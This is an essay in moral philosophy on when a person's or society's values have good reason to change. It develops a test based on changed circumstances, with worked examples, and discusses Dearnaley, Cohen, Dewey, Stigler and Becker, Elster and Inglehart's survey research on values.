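# When Should Values Change? Tests for Telling a Good Reason from a Fad

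## The question and the distinctions it needs

Value change is a shift in what a person or a society cares about, or in how much weight they give one concern relative to another. The glossary entry *value change* from IPBES, the intergovernmental science panel on biodiversity, covers both slow cultural shifts between generations and small shifts within a single life. Historians, psychologists and sociologists mostly study why these shifts happen. Ethicists also ask which of them people had good reason to make. Steinert (2023), in *Philosophy and Value*, complains that philosophers other than John Dewey have hardly taken value change seriously, although much has been written on the related topics of moral progress and moral revolutions.

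Roger Dearnaley, who writes about aligning AI with human wishes, describes the problem in *What's your P(WEIRD)?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. He imagines a future in which superintelligent AI gives people what they want, while genetic engineering and other techniques let them change what they want. If people then froze their values (value lock-in), they would keep those of the early twenty-first century. He thinks these values have not caught up even with the conditions of their own time, so the arrangement would eventually break. If people instead let their values drift, he suspects the values would take a random walk, with fad, fashion or convenience setting each step. He guesses that human values hold enough detail to fill a space of roughly a billion dimensions, and a random walk in a space that large almost never returns to where it began. He expects the walk to end only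 when it reaches a set of values that resists further revision, so drift would also end in lock-in, but of values nobody chose. He admits he does not know which dynamics would prevail. Fashions might also change while a core of values stays stable.

His solution is that values should evolve "when, but only when, there is a genuinely good reason". He tentatively suggests three signs of such a reason. The change might be one that earlier versions of the people concerned would tend to endorse, given the circumstances and enough reflection. It might respond to an actual shift in society's situation, as when industrial societies gave up feudal loyalties, under which they could not have functioned. Or it might keep some tie to the values that humans evolved with, or to biological fitness. These signs can conflict. A society that comes to accept abandoning its elderly during a long famine is responding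 to a real shift and may be improving its odds of survival, but its members in better years might have rejected the idea however long they thought about it.

The rule does not depend on the AI scenario. Parents, churches and legislatures had to decide whether to keep or change their values long before anyone imagined AI.

### Two rules in one sentence

The principle that values should change when, and only when, there is a good reason makes two separate demands. "When" requires a value to change if there is a good reason for it to, so a person violates it by keeping a value she has good reason to change. "Only when" requires a good reason for any change that does happen, so she violates it by changing a value without one.

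Suppose Ruth grew up poor and hates waste. In middle age she inherits a lot of money and makes friends who spend freely. She thinks she ought to loosen up, since she no longer needs to be careful. She has also picked up a passion for antique clocks from her new friends, for no reason she could give, and this doesn't bother her. So she thinks values should change when there is a good reason, but not only when there is one. Her brother Daniel inherits the same sum. He would be ashamed to find his priorities drifting towards those of whoever he dines with, so he thinks values should change only when there is a good reason. But he sees nothing wrong in hating waste exactly as before, because he thinks reasons permit a change in values but never require one.

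Daniel's position shows that the second half, "only when", is weak alone, because a person whose values never change satisfies it. It also puts all the burden of proof on change. Daniel got his hatred of waste from his parents, who got it from theirs, and perhaps none of them had a good reason for it. If present values are partly the result of past accidents, a rule against changing them without a good reason protects those accidents. Anyone who defends "only when" therefore has to explain why existing values deserve this protection, or accept that never having had a good reason for a value is itself a good reason to drop it.

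### What counts as a value

A value is a standing concern that a person or a society uses to judge outcomes, acts or people as better or worse. The word "standing" excludes mere tastes, such as a liking for chocolate ice cream, which nobody needs a good reason to lose. The philosopher Valerie Tiberius, whom Steinert quotes, also requires stability. She describes valuing as a fairly stable pattern of emotions and desires about a thing, which the person also takes to supply reasons for acting. Dearnaley uses the word far more broadly. In reply to a commenter, he counts as "human values" all the information that would let someone predict how a person ranks possible states of the world. On that usage every change of taste is a value change, and it would be absurdly strict to say that values should change only when there is a good reason.

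A society's values can differ from those of its members. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who describes groups in which everyone follows a norm they privately dislike because they believe the others approve of it. He thinks values can work the same way. Such a group could lose a public value overnight by finding out what its members already thought, without any member's own values changing.

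Philosophers call something a final value when people value it for its own sake, and an instrumental value when they value it for what it brings about. A hammer has instrumental value, human life has final value on most views, and many things have both. Ruth's thrift is an instrumental value if she saves to be secure, and a final value if she thinks waste is bad in itself.

Much of the disagreement over the rule depends on this distinction. One commenter on Dearnaley's post argues that the whole puzzle comes from confusing the two kinds of values. On this view, instrumental values should change as people learn how the world works, but final values should not. No fact about the world entails anything about what to want for its own sake, so a change in final values is almost certainly a loss by the only standard the person has. The commenter would therefore lock in final values, except for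 someone who values the process of changing itself.

The argument assumes that people have sorted out which of their values are final, and probably few have. Until the money arrives, Ruth may not know whether her thrift is a final value or a means to something else. Dewey went further and denied that there are any final ends. In Steinert's summary, he held that people have only "ends-in-view", provisional aims that can later become means to something else. Even if Dewey was only partly right, a rule against changing final values would be hard to apply to an actual person.

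A conditional value is one whose content includes how it varies with circumstances, meaning facts about the world outside the person's own values, such as wealth, technology, disease and population density. "Be wary of strangers when disease is common" is an example. If Ruth's value was always "avoid waste when money is short", her inheritance changed her behaviour but not her values, whereas if it was simply "avoid waste", her more relaxed spending reflects a change in her values. An observer who sees only the spending cannot tell whether her values changed.

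### What can change, and what changes it

People talk of values changing as if that meant swapping one for another. Nicholas Rescher, in a 1967 paper on the study of value change, gave a finer classification, which Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, revives:

- People acquire a value they lacked, or abandon one they had. Early users of the Internet, in Nickel's example, acquired a concern for informational privacy.
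- A value gains or loses holders within a society, which Rescher called redistribution.
- A value moves up or down in rank against others (rescaling).
- People extend a value to new things (redeployment), as when concern about suffering comes to cover animals.
- People keep a value and move the standard for meeting it (restandardisation). Most rich countries once counted a house without running water as decent housing, and now they do not.

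The classification matters because a rule against unreasoned change means something different for each entry. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz holds that people everywhere have the same ten basic values, and that only the relative importance of these values can change. If he is right, nobody ever adds or drops a basic value, so a rule against changing the list would forbid nothing, and only a rule about how people rank the values could have any effect.

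Redeployment is hard to classify. The commenter who wants final values locked gives the case of a person who values human flourishing but regards some race as subhuman, then meets its members and realises the mistake. The commenter calls this instrumental change, which seems wrong, since the person does not come to value these people as a means to anything. Instead, the person drops a false belief and applies an old final value to people it had always covered. Even if this does not count as a change in values, its consequences for the people concerned are larger than those of most outright conversions, and a test that looks only for added or dropped values would miss them.

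It also matters whose values change. Nickel objects to the Simple Change Model, in which a whole society trades one scheme of values for another. His counterexample is the sexual revolution in the United States, usually described as a move from chastity and fidelity to sexual freedom. Many evangelicals and African Americans did not make that change. Black Americans had gained control over their own reproduction only after slavery, and that control was insecure. They then faced forced sterilisation and a stigma on Black fertility, in which the pill also played a part. One group may have had good reason to change its values while another, in the same decade and with the same technology, did not. A single verdict on "society" can therefore be wrong for most of the people in it.

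Most of the causes of value change that researchers cite fall into five kinds. Circumstances change, as when Ruth gets rich. People learn something, perhaps that rotting food gives off methane. They reason, and notice that they condemn in others what they excuse in themselves. They copy those around them. And some changes happen by chance, as in the commenter's example of a bang on the head. Copying and chance produce value drift when they involve no learning, reasoning or real change in circumstances. A fad is a value that spreads mainly because others have adopted it and that would not last if people judged for themselves. Selection, unlike these five causes, makes a value more common without anyone changing their mind, because the people who hold it have more descendants.

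Real cases mix these causes. IPBES lists education among the sources of value change, and schools teach facts, train pupils to argue and pressure them to conform, all at the same time. Nickel's account of the shift towards sexual freedom mentions the pill, women's work in wartime production, religion's loss of authority and a demand for practical consistency. Identifying the cause of a change also doesn't settle whether there was a good reason for it. Most honest people first became honest by copying their parents, and there are still good reasons to be honest.

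### Better values and proper changes

Van de Poel separates accounts that explain why a value changed from accounts that judge whether the change was desirable, and he treats the two as largely independent. Judgments of desirability should also separate whether the new value is better than the old one from whether the change was legitimate. A change is legitimate if it came about by an acceptable process, whether or not the new value is correct.

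Whether a new value is better and whether the person came to it in a good way are separate judgements. If someone slips Daniel a drug that makes him generous, he may end up with a better value even though drugging him was wrong. If Ruth reads widely, thinks hard, and is misled by evidence that any careful person would have trusted, she may end up with a worse value through no fault of her own.

Dearnaley's three marks of a good reason concern different things. Whether a change responded to a real shift in society's situation depends on how it came about. Whether the new value is tied to evolved values depends on its content, whatever its history. Asking whether earlier selves endorse the new value means judging the result by the standards of the person who held the old one. A change can pass one of these tests and fail another without contradiction, so it helps to know what each one measures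 before relying on it.

### Three readings of "good reason"

What counts as a good reason for changing a value depends on what values are. Moral realists think some things are better than others regardless of how anyone feels about them, so a claim about value can be true or false, just as a claim about rainfall can. For them, a good reason is evidence of a moral fact. Rescher leaned this way. According to the reviewer M. B. M., Rescher's *Introduction to Value Theory* treats values as well or ill founded and as full of factual considerations. Realists can also accept that a change in circumstances can change what is valuable. Steinert points out that if an object's value depends on certain properties, changing those properties changes its value, and people who still value it as before are mistaken.

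Even if moral realism is true, tests of the process by which values change are useful as a check on reliability. The commenter on Dearnaley's post remarks that if realism is true and moral facts compel rational agents, everyone will converge on the good and there is little left to discuss. That holds only if people can detect those facts, and most realists grant that whole societies have missed such facts for centuries. If a value spread as a fashion does, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to be correct.

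Constructivists hold that a moral claim is correct when it would survive a suitable procedure of reasoning, and that there is no further fact for the procedure to discover. Philip Kitcher's account of moral progress is roughly constructivist. As Nickel describes it, a set of values improves as it becomes more acceptable to dissidents in an "ideal conversation". A good reason to change a value is then one that would persuade the participants in such a conversation. Judging the result is nearly the same as judging the process, because the right procedure makes the result right. The difficulty is in settling who takes part in an ideal conversation, what they know, and whether people with very different starting points would ever agree.

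Subjectivists think that things have value because people have certain attitudes towards them. On this view, a good reason to change a value must connect with something the valuer already cares about. This test works well enough when one concern seems to conflict with the rest and most of the others stay the same, but it works badly when the change is deep. Suppose that ten years from now Ruth despises thrift. She has got worse according to her earlier attitudes and better according to her later ones. Subjectivists hold that each judgement reports the attitudes of the person making it, so both can be true, and there is no third standpoint from which to say which Ruth is right. Here a realist can appeal to the facts, and a constructivist to the procedure.

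The subjectivist can still ask how Ruth's values changed, including whether anyone deceived her and whether she knew what she was giving up. These standards also have to rest on something she cares about, but the earlier and later Ruth probably agree on them, since people who disagree about thrift can both object to being fooled. This agreement is why tests of process matter more to the subjectivist than to anyone else. But it isn't guaranteed, because the change could also remove Ruth's objection to being fooled, and then only the earlier Ruth would object to how she changed.

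## The test of changed circumstances

A real shift in a society's situation seems easier to check than Dearnaley's other two signs of a good reason, because historians can find out whether a disease spread or a harvest failed. But almost every change in values happens alongside some change in circumstances, so a useful test has to distinguish people who apply their old values to new conditions from people whose values have changed.

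Conditional values suggest how to do this, since people can act on them differently in new conditions without giving them up. The same idea works for values in general. Treat a person's or a society's values as a function V, which takes in the circumstances s and gives out a weight for each concern. The weights V(s) can then vary while V stays the same. The test has four steps:

1. Record the circumstances and the weights before the change.
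2. Record both again afterwards.
3. Work out what weights the old function gives in the new circumstances.
4. Compare these with the weights people now have. If they match, only s changed, and the change passes. If they differ, V itself changed, and the change fails.

### A worked example

Suppose a society's concern to avoid strangers has a weight, w, between 0 and 100. Let d be the percentage chance that a household mixing freely with strangers catches a serious disease from them in a given year. The society's function is w = 10 + 2d, where the 10 covers wariness unrelated to disease, such as fear of theft. When d is 20, the weight is 50. If doctors and sewers bring d down to 2, the old function gives a weight of 14. The test's verdict depends on how wary people actually become.

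| Disease risk | Weight from the old function | Actual new weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 20 to 2 | 14 | 14 | Pass |
| Falls from 20 to 2 | 14 | 5 | Fail: people relaxed more than the risk explains |
| Falls from 20 to 2 | 14 | 50 | Fail: people stayed wary without the old reason |
| Stays at 20 | 50 | 14 | Fail: people relaxed with no change in risk |

The society that stays at 50 fails the test even though its people are exactly as wary as their grandparents were, because their grandparents' wariness depended on disease and theirs does not. So the test can count against keeping a value as well as against changing one, which "only when" could not do alone.

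A claim that circumstances explain "most" of a value change means little unless it specifies the function used, because two functions can give different shares that are both correct. In the society that went from 50 to 5, the old function attributes 36 of the 45 points to the lower risk, so the change might seem 80 per cent justified. But if the society's new function is w = 3 + d, it gives a weight of 23 at the old level of risk. The change of function then accounts for the fall from 50 to 23, and the lower risk accounts only for the fall from 23 to 5, which is 40 per cent of the total.

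A bigger problem is that nobody has written V down. The weights 50 and 14 fit w = 10 + 2d, but they also fit infinitely many other functions. Given any two weights, one before the change and one after, at different levels of risk, an investigator can always find a function that makes the change pass the test. She also needs evidence from other societies with different rates of disease, or from the same society when disease comes back. If a new epidemic raises d to 20 and the weight returns to 50, the function probably never changed.

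The investigator also needs to know how long to wait. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), a paper on consumer theory, points out that holding a consumer's tastes fixed assumes that the consumer's learning has settled. If the surroundings change faster than the consumer can learn, the consumer's values still depend on past experience. Likewise, if a society is still at 50 when the sewers are five years old, it may just be adjusting slowly. If its conditions keep changing, it may never catch up, and the investigator may never be able to test it fairly.

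### Fixed tastes and changing prices

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, by the Chicago economists Stigler and Becker (1977), makes the boldest use of a fixed V. They propose that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much between people, and that economists should explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. To make this plausible, they suppose that households combine market goods with time and skill to produce the things they actually want. Each of these things has a "shadow price", which is the household's cost of producing it.

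Stigler and Becker argue that people can seem to change their tastes while ultimately wanting the same things. One of their examples is that people who listen to good music tend to want more of it. On their account, the listener has become more skilled, so an hour of listening gives her more appreciation than it used to. Because appreciation now takes less time, she consumes more of it. Heroin use, by contrast, reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so he needs more heroin to get the same amount. If he cuts back on euphoria only slightly as it gets harder to produce, he takes more heroin while getting less euphoria.

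Stigler and Becker admit that fashions and fads seem an especially striking contradiction of their thesis that tastes are stable. They answer that people buy fashionable things to gain social distinction, and one person's gain in distinction is mostly another's loss. When the neighbours take up a new fashion, anyone who ignores it falls behind and has to spend more to recover. A person whose desire for distinction is constant will therefore follow one fashion after another.

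If s includes what other people have adopted, a fad passes the test of changed circumstances, because it is a response to a change in s. Leaving other people out of s altogether would go too far, since it makes sense to trust people more after they become trustworthy. It would be better for s to include the practical effects of other people's conduct, but not the approval that comes from agreeing with them.

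It is also unclear whether Stigler and Becker are claiming that preferences really are stable or that explanations that assume stable preferences are better than those that don't. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which reviews how economists have treated changing preferences, gives both readings. Stigler and Becker say that their thesis doesn't permit direct proof and should be judged by its usefulness. They even call it "trivial", since it is only advice to apply standard economic logic as far as possible. Such advice cannot show that a particular change in values was a response to circumstances.

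Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, separates what the thesis can explain from what it can't. Suppose Daniel values meeting a healthy stranger at +10 and a sick one at −100. He thinks that a fifth of strangers are sick, so a meeting is worth 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 10 = −12, and he stays at home. Each of Bradley's models allows a different explanation of why he might start going out:

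- In classical conditioning, only his information changes. He learns that the stranger at the door is healthy, so the meeting is worth +10.
- In Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, his prior beliefs can change too. He decides that only 2 per cent of strangers are sick, so a meeting is worth 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 10 = 7.8.
- In generalised conditioning, his fundamental desires can also change. He grows fonder of company and values a healthy stranger at +30, so a meeting is worth 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 30 = 4, although he thinks it as risky as ever.

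As with Ruth's spending, the behaviour alone doesn't show which of these happened. Stigler and Becker's thesis covers the cases where his fundamental desires stay fixed. Strohmaier and Messerli argue in *Preference Change* that fundamental preferences do sometimes change. A child who wanted to be a firefighter may grow up to prefer tax accounting, and they doubt that new information explains every change like this.

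*The kinematics of belief and desire* treats preference change as a matter of judgement, of making up one's mind, rather than as the mechanical output of fixed desires plus information. If this is right, people may have no V for circumstances they have never faced. They would work out what they value there only when they arrive, and the investigator would have nothing to compare the result with. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Preference change and conservatism*, criticises Bradley's approach as unrealistic and says that it neglects an important way in which preferences change.

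### New conditions and new knowledge

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worries that modern culture changes its deepest values too freely. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he describes two stories people tell to reassure themselves about such changes. In one, the context story, people apply an old conditional strategy to a new situation. For example, strangers used to bring diseases that nobody could treat, but medicine can now treat many of them, so there is less reason to avoid strangers. The host, Jim Rutt, adds that societies once had reason to repress promiscuity because it led to unwanted babies, which contraception has made much less likely.

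In the learning story, the world stays the same and people learn more about it. Hanson says people have deep goals, which should rarely change, and sub-goals meant to serve them. People may discover that a sub-goal never served the deeper goal, or that two sub-goals conflict. Rutt explains the growing acceptance of homosexuality this way. He grew up in a neighbourhood where people despised gay men, then worked at a publishing company where about a fifth of the staff were gay, and saw that they were decent people.

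Changes that fit the context story pass the test, but those that fit the learning story fail the test as stated, because s did not change. The obvious fix is to make V depend on what people believe about their circumstances. Changes that come from learning then pass, because people apply the same function to better information, but so do changes that come from being misled. If a rumour convinces a town that strangers carry plague, and the town shuts its gates, it has applied its old function to a new belief. The test must therefore also require that the new beliefs are better supported than the old ones.

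Hanson is sceptical that learning explains much. Some past societies were fairly open to homosexuality, so he doubts that anyone recently discovered what would happen if people accepted it. He also has trouble finding the new argument in most supposed cases of moral learning. His challenge is fair, but it assumes that knowledge, once discovered, stays available to everyone. Rutt did not know what historians knew about other societies, and he learned something from his colleagues even if someone else had known it for centuries.

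Hanson also mentions, without much enthusiasm, that we could return to the values of a society that worked, such as England in 1700, while keeping modern technology. He grants that this would mean giving up on adjusting values to context. Returning to those values would also fail the test, like the society that stayed at 50 after the disease had gone. To stay true to the England of 1700, people would have to find its V and apply it to antibiotics and contraception, and the result might look nothing like 1700.

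### Cohen's argument

So far we have assumed that there is a fixed V to find. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen's argument in *Facts and Principles* (2003) supports this assumption, at least for people who hold their values for reasons. Cohen argued that whenever a principle rests on a fact, it also rests on a further principle that rests on no facts. He was arguing against John Rawls and others who thought that basic principles of justice rest on facts about human beings and their societies.

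Suppose someone believes that people should keep their promises. Asked why, she says that people can't pursue their projects unless others keep promises to them. That is a fact, but it supports keeping promises only if people's projects matter. So she must also believe that people should be able to pursue their projects, and she could go on believing this even if promises turned out to be useless. Perhaps she believes it because of another fact, that people without projects are unhappy. Then she must also believe that happiness matters. The argument has three premises:

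1. If a fact supports a principle, something explains why it does.
2. The explanation includes a more basic principle, which the person would still hold if she stopped believing the fact.
3. The chain of principles and facts cannot go on forever.

So the chain ends in a principle that rests on no fact. Cohen limits this claim to people who are clear about what they believe and why. The claim is about what supports what, not about whether the final principle is true or whether people think of it first.

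In the test's terms, the fact-free principles determine V, and the facts are s. But if no fact supports a person's most basic principles, no change in the facts can give her a reason to change them. Any change in those principles is a change in V and fails the test.

Final values are a harder case, since people can value something for its own sake because of a fact about it. Steinert mentions Shelly Kagan's example of the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. If historians showed that Lincoln had used a different pen, an admirer would treasure that one instead. But her final value was always to treasure the things that made history, and she has only learned which pen it applies to. So the strict reading of the test still forbids all change in final values.

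That is a severe result. Suppose a knight still values loyalty to his lord for its own sake after feudal society has collapsed. Dearnaley treats the end of feudal loyalties as a model of justified change. On the strict reading, though, the knight would have good reason to give up his loyalty only if it had been a means to something else, such as order, or had included a condition about the kind of society he lived in; otherwise, he should keep it.

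David Miller objects in *Political Philosophy for Earthlings* (2008) that principles can presuppose facts without resting on them in the way Cohen describes. For instance, rules for sharing goods fairly make sense only where goods are scarce, but scarcity isn't what makes fairness good. Cohen can reply that the real principle is "if goods are scarce, share them fairly", which holds whether or not goods are scarce. This saves his argument, but it turns the basic principles into long lists of conditions that nobody has ever thought of, so it is doubtful that they are the values people actually hold.

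Other critics reject the second premise. Jonathan Dancy, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), holds that a fact can be a reason for acting without any general principle behind it. For example, the fact that a child is drowning is by itself a reason to jump in. The premise may also lead to a regress like the one in Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the tortoise. If a fact can't support a conclusion without a principle to connect them, perhaps the fact and the principle together can't support it without another principle, and so on. A defender of Cohen can answer that a rule of inference isn't another moral principle. On this view, people have to accept some steps in reasoning without adding premises, but "projects matter" is a substantive claim that someone could reject.

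Even if Cohen is right, the strict test might rule out very little. If a person's only fact-free principle is "do what makes lives go well", she can revise almost everything else she believes about ethics. The test rules out more when people's basic principles are more specific, but Cohen's argument doesn't establish how specific they are.

### Values as tools

John Dewey thought that people have only provisional aims, so he would have rejected the idea that the chain has a fixed top. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he describes how people revise their aims. Most of the time they act from habit and prize things without thinking. When their habits fail or conflict, they look for the source of the trouble, imagine what different courses of action would lead to, try one, and see whether it resolves the problem.

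Dewey retells a comic story by Charles Lamb in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down houses whenever they want pork. The story is funny because they treat the end as settled, no matter what it takes to reach it. Dewey argues that nobody can judge an end properly without knowing the means it requires. If he is right, a change in the available means can be a good reason to revise an end, even one that people value for its own sake.

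Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina apply this to technology in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (2022). They treat values as tools that people develop from earlier experience and use to evaluate new situations. New technologies create situations for which these tools are poorly suited. Sometimes people can deal with such a situation without changing their general values. In other cases they have to adapt an existing value, or a new one emerges.

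An example van de Poel gives elsewhere shows why a fixed V may not be enough. Mechanical ventilators and organ transplants led doctors to introduce the notion of brain death, and norms for treating the dying and the dead changed with it. Before ventilators, breathing, heartbeat and brain function usually stopped within a short time of each other, so people could respect both the living and the dead without deciding which of these mattered. Ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. It isn't obvious that the old values already settled how to treat such a patient. If they didn't, V gives no weight for the new circumstances, and the test gives no result.

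A pragmatist would use a different test: a new value passes if it deals with the situation where the old one failed, without causing worse trouble elsewhere. A change in final values can pass this test, but never the strict one. The pragmatist's test still needs a standard for what counts as dealing with a situation. Without one, a government could solve its trouble with dissidents by getting everyone to stop valuing dissent. The pragmatist can reply that other values, such as honesty and freedom, condemn this solution, and that people can question those values too when they have a reason to. This reply works as long as enough other values stay in place while people revise one.

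Matthieu Queloz offers a fuller standard in *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025), which is about when people have good reason to use the concepts they do. He says that people need particular concepts because of their concerns, capacities and circumstances, and should judge a concept by how well it meets those needs. A society in which nobody owns land has little use for the concept of trespass, but it may come to need the concept if people start fencing fields.

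This explains why new circumstances can justify new ways of evaluating things, as well as new weights for the old ones. But Queloz's standard depends on people's concerns. If their deepest concerns stay fixed while their concepts adapt, his account is close to a V(s) whose inputs also include people's capacities. If their deepest concerns change too, we need another standard to judge whether that change was good. Pragmatism fits people like Ruth, who can't say which of their values are final, much better than the strict test does, but its verdicts are less definite.

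### A circumstance for every change

Over any thirty years, incomes, technology, literacy and population all change, so someone who wants to defend a change in values can always find a circumstance to match it. Ruth could defend even her passion for antique clocks by saying that she now has a bigger house. Stigler and Becker's shadow prices make a match even easier to find, because no one can observe them directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the components of household production are very difficult to determine.

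The best reply is to require more than a change in circumstances that coincides with a change in values. The circumstance should be relevant to the value's purpose, as the risk of disease is to wariness of strangers. The value should have stayed the same where the circumstance did, and if the old circumstance returns, the old value should tend to return too. Whoever proposes the explanation should also commit to it before looking at the results.

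When researchers fix their terms like this, evidence can contradict a claim of stability. *It's complicated* (2026) used household spending data to test whether people's preferences stay stable between single life and life in a couple. The test strongly rejected stability in one of the three household panels. In a Russian panel, it did not reject stability for some sets of years (p-values of 0.138 and 0.112), partly because prices had varied too little to give the test much power.

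So the objection limits where anyone can use the test, but doesn't refute it. Researchers can compare thousands of households, while industrialisation happened to whole societies, with dozens of circumstances changing at once. For changes on that scale, often nobody will be able to tell whether a shift in values passes the test.

### Old errors

A second complaint is that the test rejects some of the best changes in values in history. If people who accept slavery come to see that it is wrong, and nothing else about their society has changed, then V has changed but s has not, so the test rejects their change of heart just as it would a random one.

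One reply is that they learned something. Perhaps they believed that enslaved people suffered less than others would, and then found out that this was false. The change then passes the test if V is repaired to take in beliefs. But Hanson is unconvinced that slavery ended because philosophers pointed out something nobody had noticed, and surely many slaveholders knew that they were causing suffering.

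Another reply uses Cohen's chain. It says that these people already believed it was wrong to make others suffer for profit, and that their V, applied consistently, always condemned slavery. This may well be true of some of them. But it changes V from what people do value to what they would value if they were consistent. A clever enough advocate can usually find some general principle in a society's past that supports the change she wants.

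It seems better to accept the complaint and weaken the test. Passing is evidence of a good reason for the change, but failing is not evidence that there was none, because people can also have good reason to correct a mistake. The test alone is therefore not enough to enforce "only when".

### Sour grapes

Some changes that look bad also pass the test. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A preference that shrinks like this to fit poor options is called adaptive. Elster suggests that we can often distinguish it from a preference based on experience by seeing what happens when the options improve. If someone lowered the branch, a fox who had only talked himself out of wanting the grapes would probably want them again, while one who had tasted and disliked them would still dislike them.

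But the test treats a return to the old weight when the old circumstances return as a sign that V hasn't changed. The fox has a stable function, in which grapes are good when he can reach them and sour when he can't. So the better a preference fits Elster's description, the more clearly it passes the test.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes meeting severely malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. Under the test, their earlier resignation counts as a response to poverty and their later anger as a response to new information. Both pass, so the test gives no reason to favour the anger.

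The natural repair is to restrict s again, so that circumstances count when they change what an outcome is like, but not when they only change whether someone can have it. This would follow the theory of rational choice, which, Elster observes, normally treats what people want as independent of what they can get. Ruth's growing tolerance of waste still passes, because wasting ten pounds does her less harm now that she is rich. The fox's change of mind about the grapes fails, because their height doesn't affect their taste. The women's resignation fails too, since clean water would have done them just as much good before the programme as after it.

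This restriction is too strict for some cases. Suppose a painter goes blind and gradually comes to care more about music and less about painting. It would be cruel to tell her that she has no good reason for this. Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately shape their desires to suit what is possible, and the painter may be one of them. But the difference is in how her values changed, and V(s) records only her circumstances and her values. Nussbaum's own solution is a list of things that all people, whatever they have learned to want, should be able to do and be, such as living in good health. It gives the right answer about clean water, but only by judging some values to be better than others, which the test of changed circumstances was supposed to avoid.

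## Evidence on whether values follow circumstances

The test of changed circumstances works only if real values change with conditions, and soon enough for an investigator to see it. A society that stays at 50 for three centuries after the disease has gone will fail the test whenever anyone applies it. How quickly values change seems to depend on how people acquire them.

Some grasshoppers grow up green in grass and dark on burnt ground. They all inherit the ability to become either colour, so the offspring of dark parents become green adults if moved to a grassy field. *Beyond nature versus culture*, by the behavioural scientist Nettle, discusses the human counterpart, which evolutionary psychologists call evoked culture, in which local conditions trigger an evolved response that people everywhere share. Where food often runs short, for example, people tend to be attracted to larger bodies.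 People in rich Western countries prefer thinner ones, though poorer groups there prefer larger bodies than richer groups do. Nettle cites an experiment in which male students preferred heavier bodies when they were hungry than after a meal. Making them feel short of money had the same effect.

Transmitted culture is what people learn from one another, such as carpet designs and beliefs about gods. Copying saves people from working things out themselves, but what they copy may be out of date. Nettle therefore expects traditions to last longest where finding out for oneself is difficult or dangerous. Meat can carry germs that cause a long infection, whereas bad fruit usually causes a brief illness. Societies have many taboos on meat and few on fruit. A meat taboo can last for centuries after it has stopped protecting anyone.

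If a population moves somewhere new, the evoked parts of its behaviour should adjust within a generation, while the transmitted parts may persist for much longer. An evoked value is close to the V(s) of the test, since evolution has supplied the function and only s varies. But natural selection can build such a response only to conditions that people's ancestors met repeatedly, so it cannot have built one to contraception or factories. Nettle thinks nobody yet knows what share of culture is evoked rather than transmitted. In a comment on Nettle's article, W. G. Runciman adds that the distinction is harder to apply to attitudes and beliefs than to mate choice. He also points out that genetically similar populations in the same environment can have very different rates of lethal violence, which is hard to explain by evoked culture alone.

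### Economic security and the lag between generations

The best-known claim that values follow circumstances comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), he argued that people who grow up poor or in danger give priority to order and economic stability, while people who grow up secure care more about free speech and having a say. He also argued that people's basic values are largely settled by adulthood. The values of a society that gets richer should therefore change slowly, as the young replace the old.

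Inglehart gave people a list of four national goals and asked them to choose the two most important. He counted anyone who chose "maintaining order" and "fighting rising prices" as a materialist, and anyone who chose "more say in government" and "free speech" as a postmaterialist. In surveys of six western European countries in 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one among people over 65, but the two groups were about equal in size among the youngest adults.

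In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008), Inglehart followed the same birth cohorts for 35 years and found that people did not become materialists as they aged, so aging does not explain this gap. People of all ages became more materialist when inflation was high, but the shift reversed afterwards, and the younger cohorts stayed more postmaterialist than their elders.

If Inglehart is right, each cohort's values fit the conditions it grew up in. He would expect Ruth, who grew up poor and got rich in middle age, to keep hating waste, and her children to mind it less. An investigator who tested Ruth's society ten years after it got rich would find that most people failed the test, and would have to wait several decades to see whether V had changed or was only catching up.

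It is less clear that the four goals measure security. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991 that the list mentions prices but not unemployment. In the early 1980s, inflation fell and unemployment rose in much of Europe. People who had stopped worrying about prices and started worrying about jobs could not choose jobs from the list, and some chose a postmaterialist goal instead. The index could then show a rise in security even though people felt less secure.

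The World Values Survey, which Inglehart founded, has since asked people in most of the world about their values. *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, used its data for 76 countries from 1981 to 2022. Countries with similar incomes tended to hold similar values throughout, as Inglehart would predict. But values across the world moved further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries diverged from the rest. Geographic closeness also became a stronger predictor of shared values. Inglehart's theory may still hold, because many adults in newly rich countries grew up poor and their values may not have caught up yet. But allowing for a long and flexible lag makes the theory harder to refute.

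Inglehart came to think the pace could vary. *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast* (2017), which he co-wrote, argues that norms about divorce, abortion, homosexuality and women's equality changed slowly for decades and then quickly. Pressure to conform at first held people to the old norms, but once enough people seemed to have accepted the new ones, it pushed the rest to accept them too. Security may have started the change, but it doesn't explain why so many people changed their views when they did.

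### What energy explains

Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford, argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that the way a society captures energy largely determines which values succeed in it. Foragers move often and own little, so they tend to dislike anyone who sets himself above the rest, but they tolerate a fair amount of violence. Farming societies depend on muscle and on organising large numbers of labourers. Their members usually accept kings, masters and the authority of husbands, and they tolerate less private violence. Societies that burn fossil fuels need mobile, educated workers and use machines for heavy labour, so their members come to favour equality and condemn violence more strongly than farmers do.

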